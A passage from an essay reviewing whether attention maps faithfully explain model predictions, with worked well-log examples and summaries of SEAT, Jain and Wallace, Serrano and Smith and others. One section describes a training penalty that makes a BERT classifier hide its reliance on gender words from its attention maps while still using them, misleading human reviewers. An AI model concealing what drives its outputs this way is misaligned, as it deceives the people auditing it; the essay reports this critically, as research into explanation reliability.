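The third condition raises a deeper difficulty because it requires that predictions barely change when attention does. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as R = ∞ and α = 0. No change to the attention weights, however large, would then affect the prediction, so attention would be irrelevant to the output it is supposed to explain.

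The formula for the prediction shows how a model could drift that way. Moving 0.1 of weight from one word to another changes the score inside σ by 0.1 times the difference between their values of θ·hₜ. If those values are 2 and −2, the score changes by 0.4. If they are 1.1 and 0.9, it changes by 0.02. A model with the second pair of values meets the condition far more easily because both words carry nearly the same evidence, so it hardly matters which one gets the weight. BERT's encoder could produce such vectors, since it mixes information from the whole sentence into every word's vector before the attention layer.

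Hu and colleagues can answer with their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. If SEAT had made its highlighted words irrelevant, removing them should have barely changed the model's confidence. But for BERT on SST, confidence fell by 0.497, compared with 0.003 under ordinary attention. SEAT beat ordinary attention on both scores in all 12 combinations they tested. R is also finite in practice, so a large enough shift of weight may still change the prediction.

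This is a good answer to the objection that the highlighted words don't matter, but it is less convincing about the attention weights. Removing a word also removes its influence on the vectors of all the other words, so the prediction can change even if the attention layer contributes little. If BERT's overlap was close to 93%, the two methods highlighted mostly the same words. Most of the rise from 0.003 to 0.497 would then come from a change in how removing those words affects the prediction, not from a better choice of words. The effect was also much smaller on Rotten Tomatoes, where BERT's comprehensiveness rose only from 0.001 to 0.040.

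The ablation complicates the paper's claim that greater stability produces a more faithful interpretation. On SST, adding the stability term by itself improved sufficiency in all three architectures but lowered comprehensiveness in all three, from 5.18 to 2.22 in the BiLSTM. A difference between two probabilities can't be that large, so these scores too must be on another scale. When the overlap term was already present, adding the stability term improved both scores. Stability seems to have helped only when the overlap term had already determined which words to highlight.

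### Later versions of the idea

Several of the same researchers have since revised the definition. For vision transformers, Hu and colleagues dropped the comparison with ordinary attention and applied the stability condition to the attention map itself. Their method adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to the unchanged transformer. The nearest equivalent in well logging would be to filter the curves before interpreting them.

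*Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that classify points in a network of connections. It brought back overlap with ordinary attention and used four conditions, with separate ones for a stable map and a stable prediction. But the condition for a stable map adds noise directly to the weights and checks whether the top k stay the same, which depends only on the gaps between the weights. For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first stays the largest as long as the noise changes each weight by less than 0.1. A sharply peaked map would therefore pass even if it had nothing to do with the prediction.

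The journal version of SEAT, *Towards stable and explainable attention mechanisms* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), adds a second definition, SEAT++, to make the interpretation itself more stable.

When Kurek and colleagues repeated the vision experiments, they found a counterexample to one of the theorems, and the cleaning step increased running time more than tenfold in some cases. They also attacked the images and compared each resulting map with the object's true outline. With the cleaning step, the accuracy of plain attention maps rose from 0.64 to 0.67 in one transformer and fell from 0.66 to 0.60 in another. The accuracy of a method that combines attention with gradients rose in both. This comparison tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since a model may recognise a boat by the water around it. Kurek and colleagues concluded that a model that meets the definition is better called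 a robust vision transformer than a faithful one.

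## The case against reading stability as faithfulness

Suppose a programmer changes GIAT so that it displays one fixed attention map beside every prediction, whatever the logs contain. Noise can't alter this map, so its PCC and SSIM are both 1, perfect stability scores that GIAT's real maps don't reach. But a geologist couldn't learn from it why the model classified one bed as shale and the next as sandstone.

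Nobody would publish such a map, but a subtler version is easier to miss. The programmer could store one map for each rock type and display the one that matches the predicted label. The maps would then vary down the well, and each could show a setting that a geologist finds plausible for that rock. Noise would change the map only when it changed the label.

Training can also unintentionally push a model towards a fixed map. Subhash and colleagues point out that naively minimising an explanation's sensitivity leads, in the extreme, to a constant and trivial explanation. SEAT guards against this by keeping its weights close to ordinary attention.

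### A perfect score for an empty explanation

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general stability score, the Explanation Reliability Index. It equals 1/(1 + Δ), where the drift, Δ, is the average distance between an explanation and those produced after small changes. A drift of 0 gives an index of 1, and a drift of 0.05 gives about 0.95. The changes can be noise in the input, a nearly duplicate feature, a retrained model, a shift in the data or a step to the next moment in a time series.

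They also applied the index to deliberately uninformative explanations. They measured usefulness by how well an explanation's top-ranked features predicted the outcome. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. Gradient times input, the only real method in this comparison, multiplies each input by the slope of the model's output with respect to that input.

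| Explanation | Index over time | Usefulness (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average explanation, shown for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Arbitrary constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Here the more stable explanations were less useful, but when Sengupta and colleagues compared several ordinary methods in another test, the more stable ones tended to be more useful. They conclude that reliability, as they define it, is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

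A constant explanation can also be exactly right. Suppose a model's shale score rises by 0.03 for every extra API unit of gamma radiation, at every reading. An explanation that gives this slope is both constant and faithful. Its index is 1, the same as the arbitrary constant's, so a reader can't tell from the index alone which explanation is faithful.

The same difficulty affects MCIR, a method that Sengupta and colleagues developed. Its drift was zero by construction in all 12 of their main tests. They argue that MCIR's explanations, unlike a constant one, vary with the input and the model. That may be true, but a reader would need evidence other than the index to confirm it.

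### When a model's output jumps

Sengupta and colleagues also prove that stability and a form of faithfulness are sometimes incompatible. Let f be the model, E(x) the explanation for input x, and d the distance between two explanations. They call E locally faithful at x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every input x′ close enough to x,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

The explanation must change by at least a fixed proportion of any change in the output. This non-triviality condition excludes constant explanations, which are stable under any model.

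The theorem is that no explanation can be both locally faithful and stable at a point where f is discontinuous, meaning that arbitrarily small changes to x can change the output by at least some fixed amount, η. The proof is that stability requires the change in the explanation to shrink to zero as the change in the input does, but local faithfulness keeps it at cη or more.

For example, suppose a model outputs 1 (shale) when the gamma-ray reading is at least 75 API units, and 0 otherwise. If c is 0.5, the explanations at 74.99 and 75.01 must differ by at least 0.5, and this minimum stays the same however close the two readings are, as long as they remain on opposite sides of the threshold.

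Transformers like GIAT normally produce probabilities that vary continuously, so the theorem strictly applies only to the final label. But a steep rise in probability causes a similar problem. If the probability of shale climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 between 74 and 76 API units, the condition with c = 0.5 forces the explanation to change by at least 0.4 over two API units, a difference smaller than the gamma-ray tool's error. Near a boundary between two rocks, or in a chaotic Earth system, a map that responds to the model's output may therefore have to be unstable.

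The condition is a poor definition of faithfulness. It excludes the correct explanation of the model with a constant slope, because that explanation stays the same while the output changes. It also admits some useless explanations, such as an E that multiplies the model's output by a fixed list of numbers. This E changes whenever the output does, but it ranks the features in the same order for every input.

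The statement "the label depends on whether the gamma-ray reading reaches 75" faithfully explains the model with a cut-off at 75, and it is stable because it holds on both sides of the jump. So the theorem shows that an explanation can't stay steady while tracking an output that jumps. This is narrower than the claim that faithfulness and stability conflict, but it still matters for attention maps, because they can't state a rule in words.

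### Smoothing the explanation of a fragile model

Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that an explanation's robustness depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gives robust explanations without further intervention. They also prove that combining a fragile model with a kernel, which in effect averages the model's behaviour over nearby inputs, makes its explanations strictly more robust. However, this may also make the explanations less faithful.

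They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the model's slope over many copies of an input, each with random noise added. They also report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four types of network.

A simple function shows how the trade-off arises. Let x be the distance of a gamma-ray reading above a cut-off, in tens of API units, and let f(x) = max(0, x). Many neural networks use this function, known as ReLU. Its slope is 1 above the cut-off and 0 below it, so a slightly higher reading raises the output at x = 0.1, one API unit above the cut-off, but has no effect at x = −0.1, one unit below.

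If SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, its average slope is the share of noisy copies above the cut-off, which is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed slopes are Φ(0.2) = 0.58 and Φ(−0.2) = 0.42. The last column of the table below gives the Explanation Reliability Index, with the difference between the two slopes as the drift.

| Width of smoothing, σ | Slope at x = 0.1 | Slope at x = −0.1 | Difference | 1/(1 + difference) |
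|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Smoothing with a width of 0.5 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.86 but makes the explanation wrong at both points. The smoothed explanation attributes some influence to a small change below the cut-off, which has none, and understates the influence above the cut-off by almost half. As the smoothing widens, both slopes approach 0.5, so the explanation approaches a constant.

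The smoothed slopes correctly describe a different function, the average of f over the noise. At x = −0.1 that function equals 0.15, while the model's output is 0. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls such a function a surrogate and measures the "explanation gap" it creates. Mathematical guarantees can have the same limitation. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) notes that guarantees obtained by smoothing a classifier apply to the smoothed version, not the original.

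A defender of smoothing could reply that the geologist doesn't need the slope at a single point. A width of 0.5 is 5 API units here, about the size of the tool's random error. Moving the reading from 5 units below −0.1 to 5 units above it raises the output from 0 to 0.4, an average slope of 0.4. The smoothed slope of 0.42 describes a change of that size well. This defense is fair if the researcher states the width and presents the result as the model's average behaviour over that range, not as the slope at the reading itself.

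Smoothing can even improve faithfulness when a model has fine ripples. For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between 11 and −9 as x changes by about 0.003. A slope of 11 predicts that increasing x by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.1, but the actual rise is always between 0.08 and 0.12. Smoothing with a width of 0.01 gives a slope of 1.00, which predicts a rise of 0.10.

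*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) reports a test of SmoothGrad on images of handwritten digits, with smoothing widths from 0.1 to 2.0. As the width increased, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity, which measures how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, fell at first and then gradually rose. A moderate amount of smoothing therefore made the explanations both steadier and more faithful, but the steadiest explanations were not the most faithful.

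*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes another stabilising method, MeTFA, which slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on standard measures but raised it on measures that allow for noise. So whether smoothing helps depends partly on whether users want an explanation for the exact input or for a range of inputs around it.

These results mostly concern gradient explanations, which researchers calculate from a finished model. GIAT's bias matrix is part of the model, so the proof for SmoothGrad doesn't show that GIAT's maps are unfaithful. Applying Tan and Tian's more favourable result to GIAT would require evidence that the model itself is robust, which GIAT's noise test doesn't provide.

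### Robust predictions and robust explanations

Even steady predictions might not be enough. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested image classifiers against two kinds of attack. One adds a small, carefully chosen disturbance to make the model mislabel an image. The other keeps the label the same and tries to make the explanation resemble that of a different image. The further apart the two explanations remain, the better the model has resisted the second attack.

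The two kinds of robustness seemed at first to go together. Chen and colleagues trained a series of models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with increasing emphasis on resisting mislabelling. Accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 34.9%, and the remaining distance between explanations nearly doubled.

They then separated the two by adding a term to the training loss that penalised changes in the explanation under random noise in one version and rewarded them in the other. The results below are for one network, ResNet18, on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 categories. Distances are in units of 10⁻⁷.

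| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Distance before attack | Distance after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.3% | 0.0% | 1.13 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial | 26.3% | 10.8% | 3.12 | 2.35 |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 26.0% | 10.8% | 1.97 | 1.44 |
| Adversarial, with reward | 26.1% | 10.7% | 4.41 | 3.02 |

The last three models resisted mislabelling equally well, but their explanations ended at very different distances from the attacker's target. Penalising changes under random noise, the kind of change that GIAT's test measures, left the explanations closer to the target. Chen and colleagues conclude that classification robustness and explanation robustness are not strongly correlated.

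Their measure of explanation robustness needs careful interpretation, however, because the explanations with the penalty were already closer to their targets before the attack began. The attack then removed 27% of the distance, compared with 25% without the penalty and 32% with the reward, so relative to their starting distance, the explanations with the penalty were not much easier to move. They may have become more alike instead. If every image had the same explanation, the distance would be zero from the start, which would give the worst possible score on this measure and the best possible score on the Explanation Reliability Index.

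Chen and colleagues' finding doesn't contradict Tan and Tian's theorem, because a model can be robust in more than one sense. If the rippled function's label depends only on whether f(x) is positive, a small disturbance can't change the label unless x is very close to zero. The labels are therefore robust almost everywhere, but the slope still swings between 11 and −9. Robust labels alone don't make a gradient explanation robust.

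Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, identify curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes, as the missing ingredient. For a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w·x), where w is a list of weights and H a smooth function, they derive a limit on how far the slopes at two inputs can differ:

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

Here H″ is the curvature of H. For the rippled function it reaches 10,000, so a tiny change in the input can produce a large change in the slope. The proof covers only one layer, but it explains how a model's output can be steady while its gradient explanation is not. It also shows how Tan and Tian's result applies in practice. Training that lowers curvature steadies the explanation by changing the model, so the explanation does not have to be smoothed afterwards.

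### Stability as a screen

Stability is still informative when a tester compares it with the model's behaviour. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that an explanation should change where the model's behaviour changes. Their metric, relative output stability, is higher when an explanation is less stable. It divides the proportional change in the explanation by the change in the model's output scores, then takes the largest result among slightly altered inputs that keep the same label.

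Suppose noise changes an explanation by 40%. If the output scores change by only 0.02, the ratio of explanation change to output change is 0.4/0.02 = 20, which is a warning sign. If the scores change by 2, the ratio is 0.2, and the explanation may have changed because the model's behaviour did.

A model can also reach the same output through different internal steps, as in the earlier example of two logging passes over one sandstone. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer another version of the measure that divides by the change in the model's internal representations. If the representations and the output barely change while the map changes completely, the map is probably at fault.

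These measures can disagree with a simple noise test. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand deliberately harmful changes to its inputs, made explanations steadier under random noise when measured by SSIM. But it worsened relative output stability in all six combinations of dataset and explanation method that they tabulated. Adding a smoothing layer inside the network partly reversed this decline. So a map can score better on a test like GIAT's and still change more than the change in the model's output warrants.

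A low ratio doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a map that is the same for every input has a ratio of zero. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, SmoothGrad was the most stable method on average, so anyone choosing by stability alone would have picked it. Tan and Tian later proved that SmoothGrad has a trade-off between stability and faithfulness.

People may find it hard to tell stability from faithfulness. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students explanations from three kinds of model and asked whether they trusted each classification. The average rating rose from 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary models to 3.14 for models with adversarial training and smoothing. Faithfulness scores for the same explanation method rose only from 0.22 to 0.23 on one of the two datasets and from 0.20 to 0.24 on the other, though the ratings and scores use different scales, so the increases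 aren't directly comparable. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about ten percentage points on both datasets, so the students had more trust in the less accurate models.

The value of passing a stability test depends on how often unfaithful explanations pass it too. Suppose that half of 100 attention maps are faithful, and that 90% of the faithful maps and 60% of the unfaithful ones are stable. Then 45 faithful and 30 unfaithful maps pass, so a map that passes has a 60% chance of being faithful, up from 50%. Only 5 of the 25 maps that fail are faithful (20%), so in this example a geologist learns more from a failed test than from a passed one.

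Now suppose a developer adds a component that steadies almost every map, so that 98% of both faithful and unfaithful maps pass. Stability scores improve, but if the number of faithful maps is unchanged, the test no longer separates the two groups. A map that passes has a 50% chance of being faithful, the same as before the test. GIAT's bias matrix could have this effect, since it can hold a map steady even when the transformer's learned preferences reverse. A PCC of 0.88 from GIAT is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same score from a model not designed to produce steady maps.

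## Whether attention weights show what the model used

A noise test can help a geologist only if attention weights show what the model used. If they don't, making them more stable won't change that. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly about text classifiers, and most of the arguments also apply to well logs.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested networks that read a text in order and then combine the words' vectors with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weights to different words should change the prediction.

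To compare attention with other measures, they ranked the words in each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they left each word out. Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 when the rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. The average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.50, depending on the dataset and the label. It was 0.36 for film reviews that the model labelled negative, which means agreement on about 68% of pairs.

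They then changed only the attention weights of trained models. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched, one text at a time, for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. The difference often came close to the maximum possible, a Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of 0.69. In one negative film review, the original weights focused on the word "waste" and the altered weights on "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. The exceptions included cases where a model decided from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Changing its attention weights did change the answer, probably because a few words such as "diabetic" are enough to determine it.

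Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced those altered weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them. An average review in one of the datasets has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second doesn't refute the first.

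They started with a simpler check, giving every word the same weight and retraining the model. On one set of news articles, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Attention can't explain much in a model that performs almost as well without it, so they dropped the two news datasets from the rest of their tests. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did contribute to performance there. Li, Yang and Li could run the same check on *GIAT*. They removed the bias matrix, but that leaves the learned attention in place and doesn't show how much the model's performance depends on it.

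Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained whole models to reproduce the original model's predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This was harder than altering the weights for one text at a time, but it worked. On film reviews, one such model had an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average JSD between the two models' attention weights was 0.405. Finally, they used each set of weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

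| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than the adversarial ones on three of the four datasets. This is good evidence that ordinary training directs attention to words that matter for the task, but weaker evidence about what the original model used, because a word can be useful to a second network even if it had little effect on the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their adversarial models should make anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation cautious.

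Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and recorded whether the predicted label changed. In a network that attends to sentences, the label changed in 9–14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Doing the same for a random sentence changed it in 2–5%. So high attention indicates importance, but in the great majority of texts the model gave the same label without its most attended sentence.

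They also removed items one at a time until the label changed. This usually took fewer removals when items were ranked by gradient than when they were ranked by attention. In every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. In models without an encoder, where each vector still stood for one word, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This seems to me the most useful result of the dispute, because it links the reliability of attention to whether the model mixes information between words, which a developer can check.

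Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can hide a model's evidence on purpose. They added a penalty to the training loss:

−λ log(1 − a)

Here a is the share of attention on a list of forbidden words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 1, the penalty is 0.69 for a share of 0.5 and only 0.01 for a share of 0.01. One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians in short biographies, using data in which gender helped to predict the answer. BERT's average attention to words such as "she" and "Mr" fell from 13.9% to 0.01%, while its accuracy stayed at 97.2%. Its accuracy was only 95.0% when those words were removed from the text, so the manipulated model was still using them.

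Three graduate students then looked at attention maps from a simpler network trained on the same task. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the maps showed ordinary attention, and none when the maps showed manipulated attention. They rated the misleading maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4).

Ordinary training contains no such penalty, and nobody suggests that Li, Yang and Li meant to mislead anyone. But the experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate and produce a sensible-looking map while relying on something other than what the map highlights. Pruthi and colleagues add that a reader would need to know the training objective before drawing conclusions from a map. The reader would also need to know whether a bias matrix steers attention by design.

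### Attention in current transformers

Most of the 2019 experiments used a single attention layer on top of an older kind of network, but recent work on transformers is also critical of raw attention maps. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls them unreliable as causal explanations, while noting that researchers still find them practical for debugging.

There are good reasons for that habit. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites findings that some sets of attention weights follow grammatical relations, most closely in a model's middle layers. It also describes a form of scaled attention, in which a large weight counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a court case, repeats Wiegreffe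 and Pinter's defence that attention gives one possible explanation rather than the only one. It then tests its attention maps by removing the most attended sentences and checking whether the predictions change, which is the right way to support such a claim.

The 2026 experiment closest to GIAT is in Dangal and Shakya's *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before softmax, just as GIAT adds M. With a constant of 2, attention to those positions rose by 16% in one language model and 24% in another. The models' ability to use earlier text hardly changed. Two of the four models showed no effect, one showed signs of harm, and one had mixed results that came to roughly zero.

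This is a fairly mild intervention on small models, the largest with 3.2 billion parameters. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens (words or pieces of words), but looked for effects at distances of 40 to 90 tokens. Their models also hadn't been trained with the added constant, whereas GIAT is trained with M and is much less accurate without it. The result suggests that a brighter cell in an attention map need not mean more influence on the output, but it doesn't suggest that M has no effect.

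In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the words' vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. If this holds generally, a map can still look convincing after the information behind it is gone, which would be a problem for noise tests. However, they give no figures for this result and judged the structure by eye.

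They also found that by the middle layers a word's vector no longer resembled its starting vector. This fits the idea that positions lose their identity, though a layer could also re-encode a word in a new form that still identifies it.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Leaving out normalisation, the attention step in one transformer layer turns the vector at depth i into

xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ aₕᵢⱼ Wₕvₕⱼ

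The index h runs over the layer's heads, which are its separate sets of attention weights, and j runs over the depths. The bypass carries xᵢ, the vector for depth i, forward unchanged. The weight aₕᵢⱼ multiplies the value vₕⱼ, and the learned matrix Wₕ converts the head's result for use in the next step. An attention map shows only the weights aₕᵢⱼ from this formula.

A hypothetical example shows how much that can hide. Suppose a layer has two heads and attends to depths A and B, and each Wv is a single number that counts as evidence for sandstone.

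| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Wv at A | Wv at B | A's contribution | B's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Head 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Average weight or total | 0.85 | 0.15 | | | −0.01 | 0.40 |

A map of the average weights would be brightest at A, even though A contributes almost nothing and B provides nearly all the evidence that comes through attention. If the depth's own vector contributes 3.0, neither A nor B matters much. Pruthi and colleagues found that when the penalty forced a network's attention away from the forbidden words, the network compensated through the value term by making those words' vectors longer.

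Very different attention weights can give exactly the same weighted average. If three depths have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0, 1 and 0 produce 2, and so do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. Later layers receive the same input in both cases, although the first set puts all the weight on the middle depth and the second puts none there.

Stacking layers also makes attention weights harder to interpret, because after the first layer the vector at one depth can contain information from other depths. Suppose that in the first layer depth A takes 30% of its new vector from itself and 70% from depth B, while B keeps its own. In the second layer, A takes 90% from itself and 10% from B. The second layer's attention map shows A relying mostly on itself, but only 27% (0.9 × 0.3) of A's resulting vector comes from A's original readings, and the other 73% comes from B's.

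Attention rollout, described in *In Transformer We Trust?*, does this multiplication through all the layers. It assumes that weights represent the proportions in which vectors mix, so it corrects for the layers but not for the size of the values. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists corrections for the values, including one that accounts for the length of the transformed vectors. A geologist would do better with a corrected map than a raw one, but the correction is still calculated from the model's internals, and somebody has to check it against the model's behaviour.

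### Tests of faithfulness

Most such checks change the input and watch the output. Let s(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label for the logs x, and let R be the set of depths that a map highlights. Write x∖R for the logs with those depths replaced, and x_R for the logs with only those depths kept. In the formulation that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, the two scores from the SEAT experiments are:

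- Comprehensiveness: s(x) − s(x∖R). A high score means that the prediction depends on the highlighted depths.
- Sufficiency: s(x) − s(x_R). A low score means that the highlighted depths are enough to support the prediction.

A deletion test replaces the depths in order of their supposed importance, starting with the highest. If S_k is the set of the top k depths, the test's score is the average of s(x) − s(x∖S_k) over several values of k. If the ranking is good, the probability falls early.

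Weight randomisation tests an explanation map by changing the model. The tester computes the map E(f_θ, x) from the trained model, replaces some or all of the learned parameters θ with random ones θ′, and measures how similar E(f_θ, x) and E(f_θ′, x) are. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on what those parameters had learned. Changing is only a minimum requirement for a faithful map, since an unfaithful one can change too.

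This test would be particularly informative for GIAT. In the earlier example of a large bias, the transformer's learned scores for three depths were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose randomising the transformer changes them to −0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. Without a bias, the PCC between the old and new weights is −1.00, a complete reversal. With a bias of 4 on the first depth, it is 1.00, so the map would keep almost the same pattern even though the transformer had lost everything it had learned about where to attend. Li, Yang and Li could fairly answer that the filters behind M also learned from data, so a tester should randomise the filters and the transformer separately and report both results.

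### A deletion test on four depths

The next table shows an invented stretch of clean sandstone. The model labels the rock at 2,001.0 metres as sandstone with a probability of 0.90, using the attention weights shown. The last two columns give the new probability when a tester replaces all the readings at one depth with zeros or with those of a typical shale.

| Depth (m) | Gamma ray (API) | Density (g/cm³) | Attention weight | Probability after zeros | Probability after shale readings |
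|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000.0 | 30 | 2.33 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| 2,000.5 | 32 | 2.32 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 2,001.0 | 31 | 2.32 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2,001.5 | 29 | 2.31 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The attention map looks faithful when the readings at the most attended depth are replaced with zeros, which causes the largest fall of any depth (0.38), but badly wrong when they are replaced with shale readings, which causes the smallest (0.02). The label apparently depends on the readings at 2,001.0 metres itself.

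The shale result deserves more trust, because no rock has readings of zero. A density of zero is a vacuum, and a sonic time of zero means sound crosses the rock instantly. The training data contained nothing like this, so the model's probability may fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because useful evidence is missing. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights after removing one because they had a similar concern.

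A tester can cut a sentence from a court case and still have a readable document, but cutting a depth from a well log would shift every bed below it, so something has to fill the gap. Subhash and colleagues call the filler a reference value. Many developers rescale each curve so that its average is zero, in which case filling the gap with zero gives it an average reading. This is less extreme than a zero on the original scale, but it can still be unrealistic. In a well that is half clean sandstone at 20 API units and half shale at 100, the average is 60, which might be rare in either rock.

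Even the shale readings aren't entirely realistic. The depths are half a metre apart, and logging tools would blur a real shale that thin into a weak bump over several readings, rather than record one full-strength reading between two clean sands. A tester could replace a thicker interval and smooth its edges, but would then no longer know which depth within it mattered.

### When the tests disagree

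Even if a tester settles on realistic replacements, the choice of test can decide which map scores better. Suppose a model gives sandstone a probability of 0.6 if there is a clean sand reading at one or both of two depths, A and B, and 0.9 if there is also a shale bed, C, directly above. With clean sand at neither A nor B, the probability is 0.1. All three features are present, and two maps each highlight one of them.

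| Highlighted | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

The map that highlights C scores better on comprehensiveness, because B can stand in for A, but the map that highlights A scores better on sufficiency, because C alone supports almost none of the prediction. Neither result is an error. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal can occur between any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity.

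They trace the disagreement to the explanations themselves. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so it can be checked only if the explanation makes a definite claim. A highlighted depth could mean that the label would change without it, or that it alone would be enough to produce the label. Numerical scores could also be predictions of how far the output will move. To show the differences, they rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: the altered inputs, what counts as a good response to them, and how to combine the results. They argue against looking for one correct criterion and say that a tester should justify each part by what people will use the explanation for.

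Shanklin and colleagues use the example of the notice a US lender must send after refusing credit, which gives the principal reasons for the refusal. They argue that the refused applicant should be compared with one who only just qualified, since the notice explains why the refused applicant did not. Factors that act together are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects evenly gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either reason in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues leave this conflict open, so their framework narrows the choice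 but doesn't always settle it. The framework also covers only tests that change the input, so it excludes weight randomisation.

The engineer planning cement wants to know why the model labelled an interval shale and not sandstone. By the same reasoning as in the credit case, the replacement readings should come from a clean sandstone, the alternative that would change the plan. Since the engineer needs to know which beds to recheck, comprehensiveness fits better than sufficiency, as long as the tester also replaces beds in combination. Otherwise a bed like A, which has a substitute, would look irrelevant.

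*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. A developer could abuse this by running all eight criteria and publishing only the most flattering result. The choice of replacement readings can also change the result. In the four-depth example, the same map has a comprehensiveness of 0.38 or 0.02 for its brightest depth, depending only on which readings replace the removed ones. Developers should therefore choose the test and the replacement readings before seeing any scores, and publish their reasons for both choices.

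## Whether explanations of Earth systems should be stable

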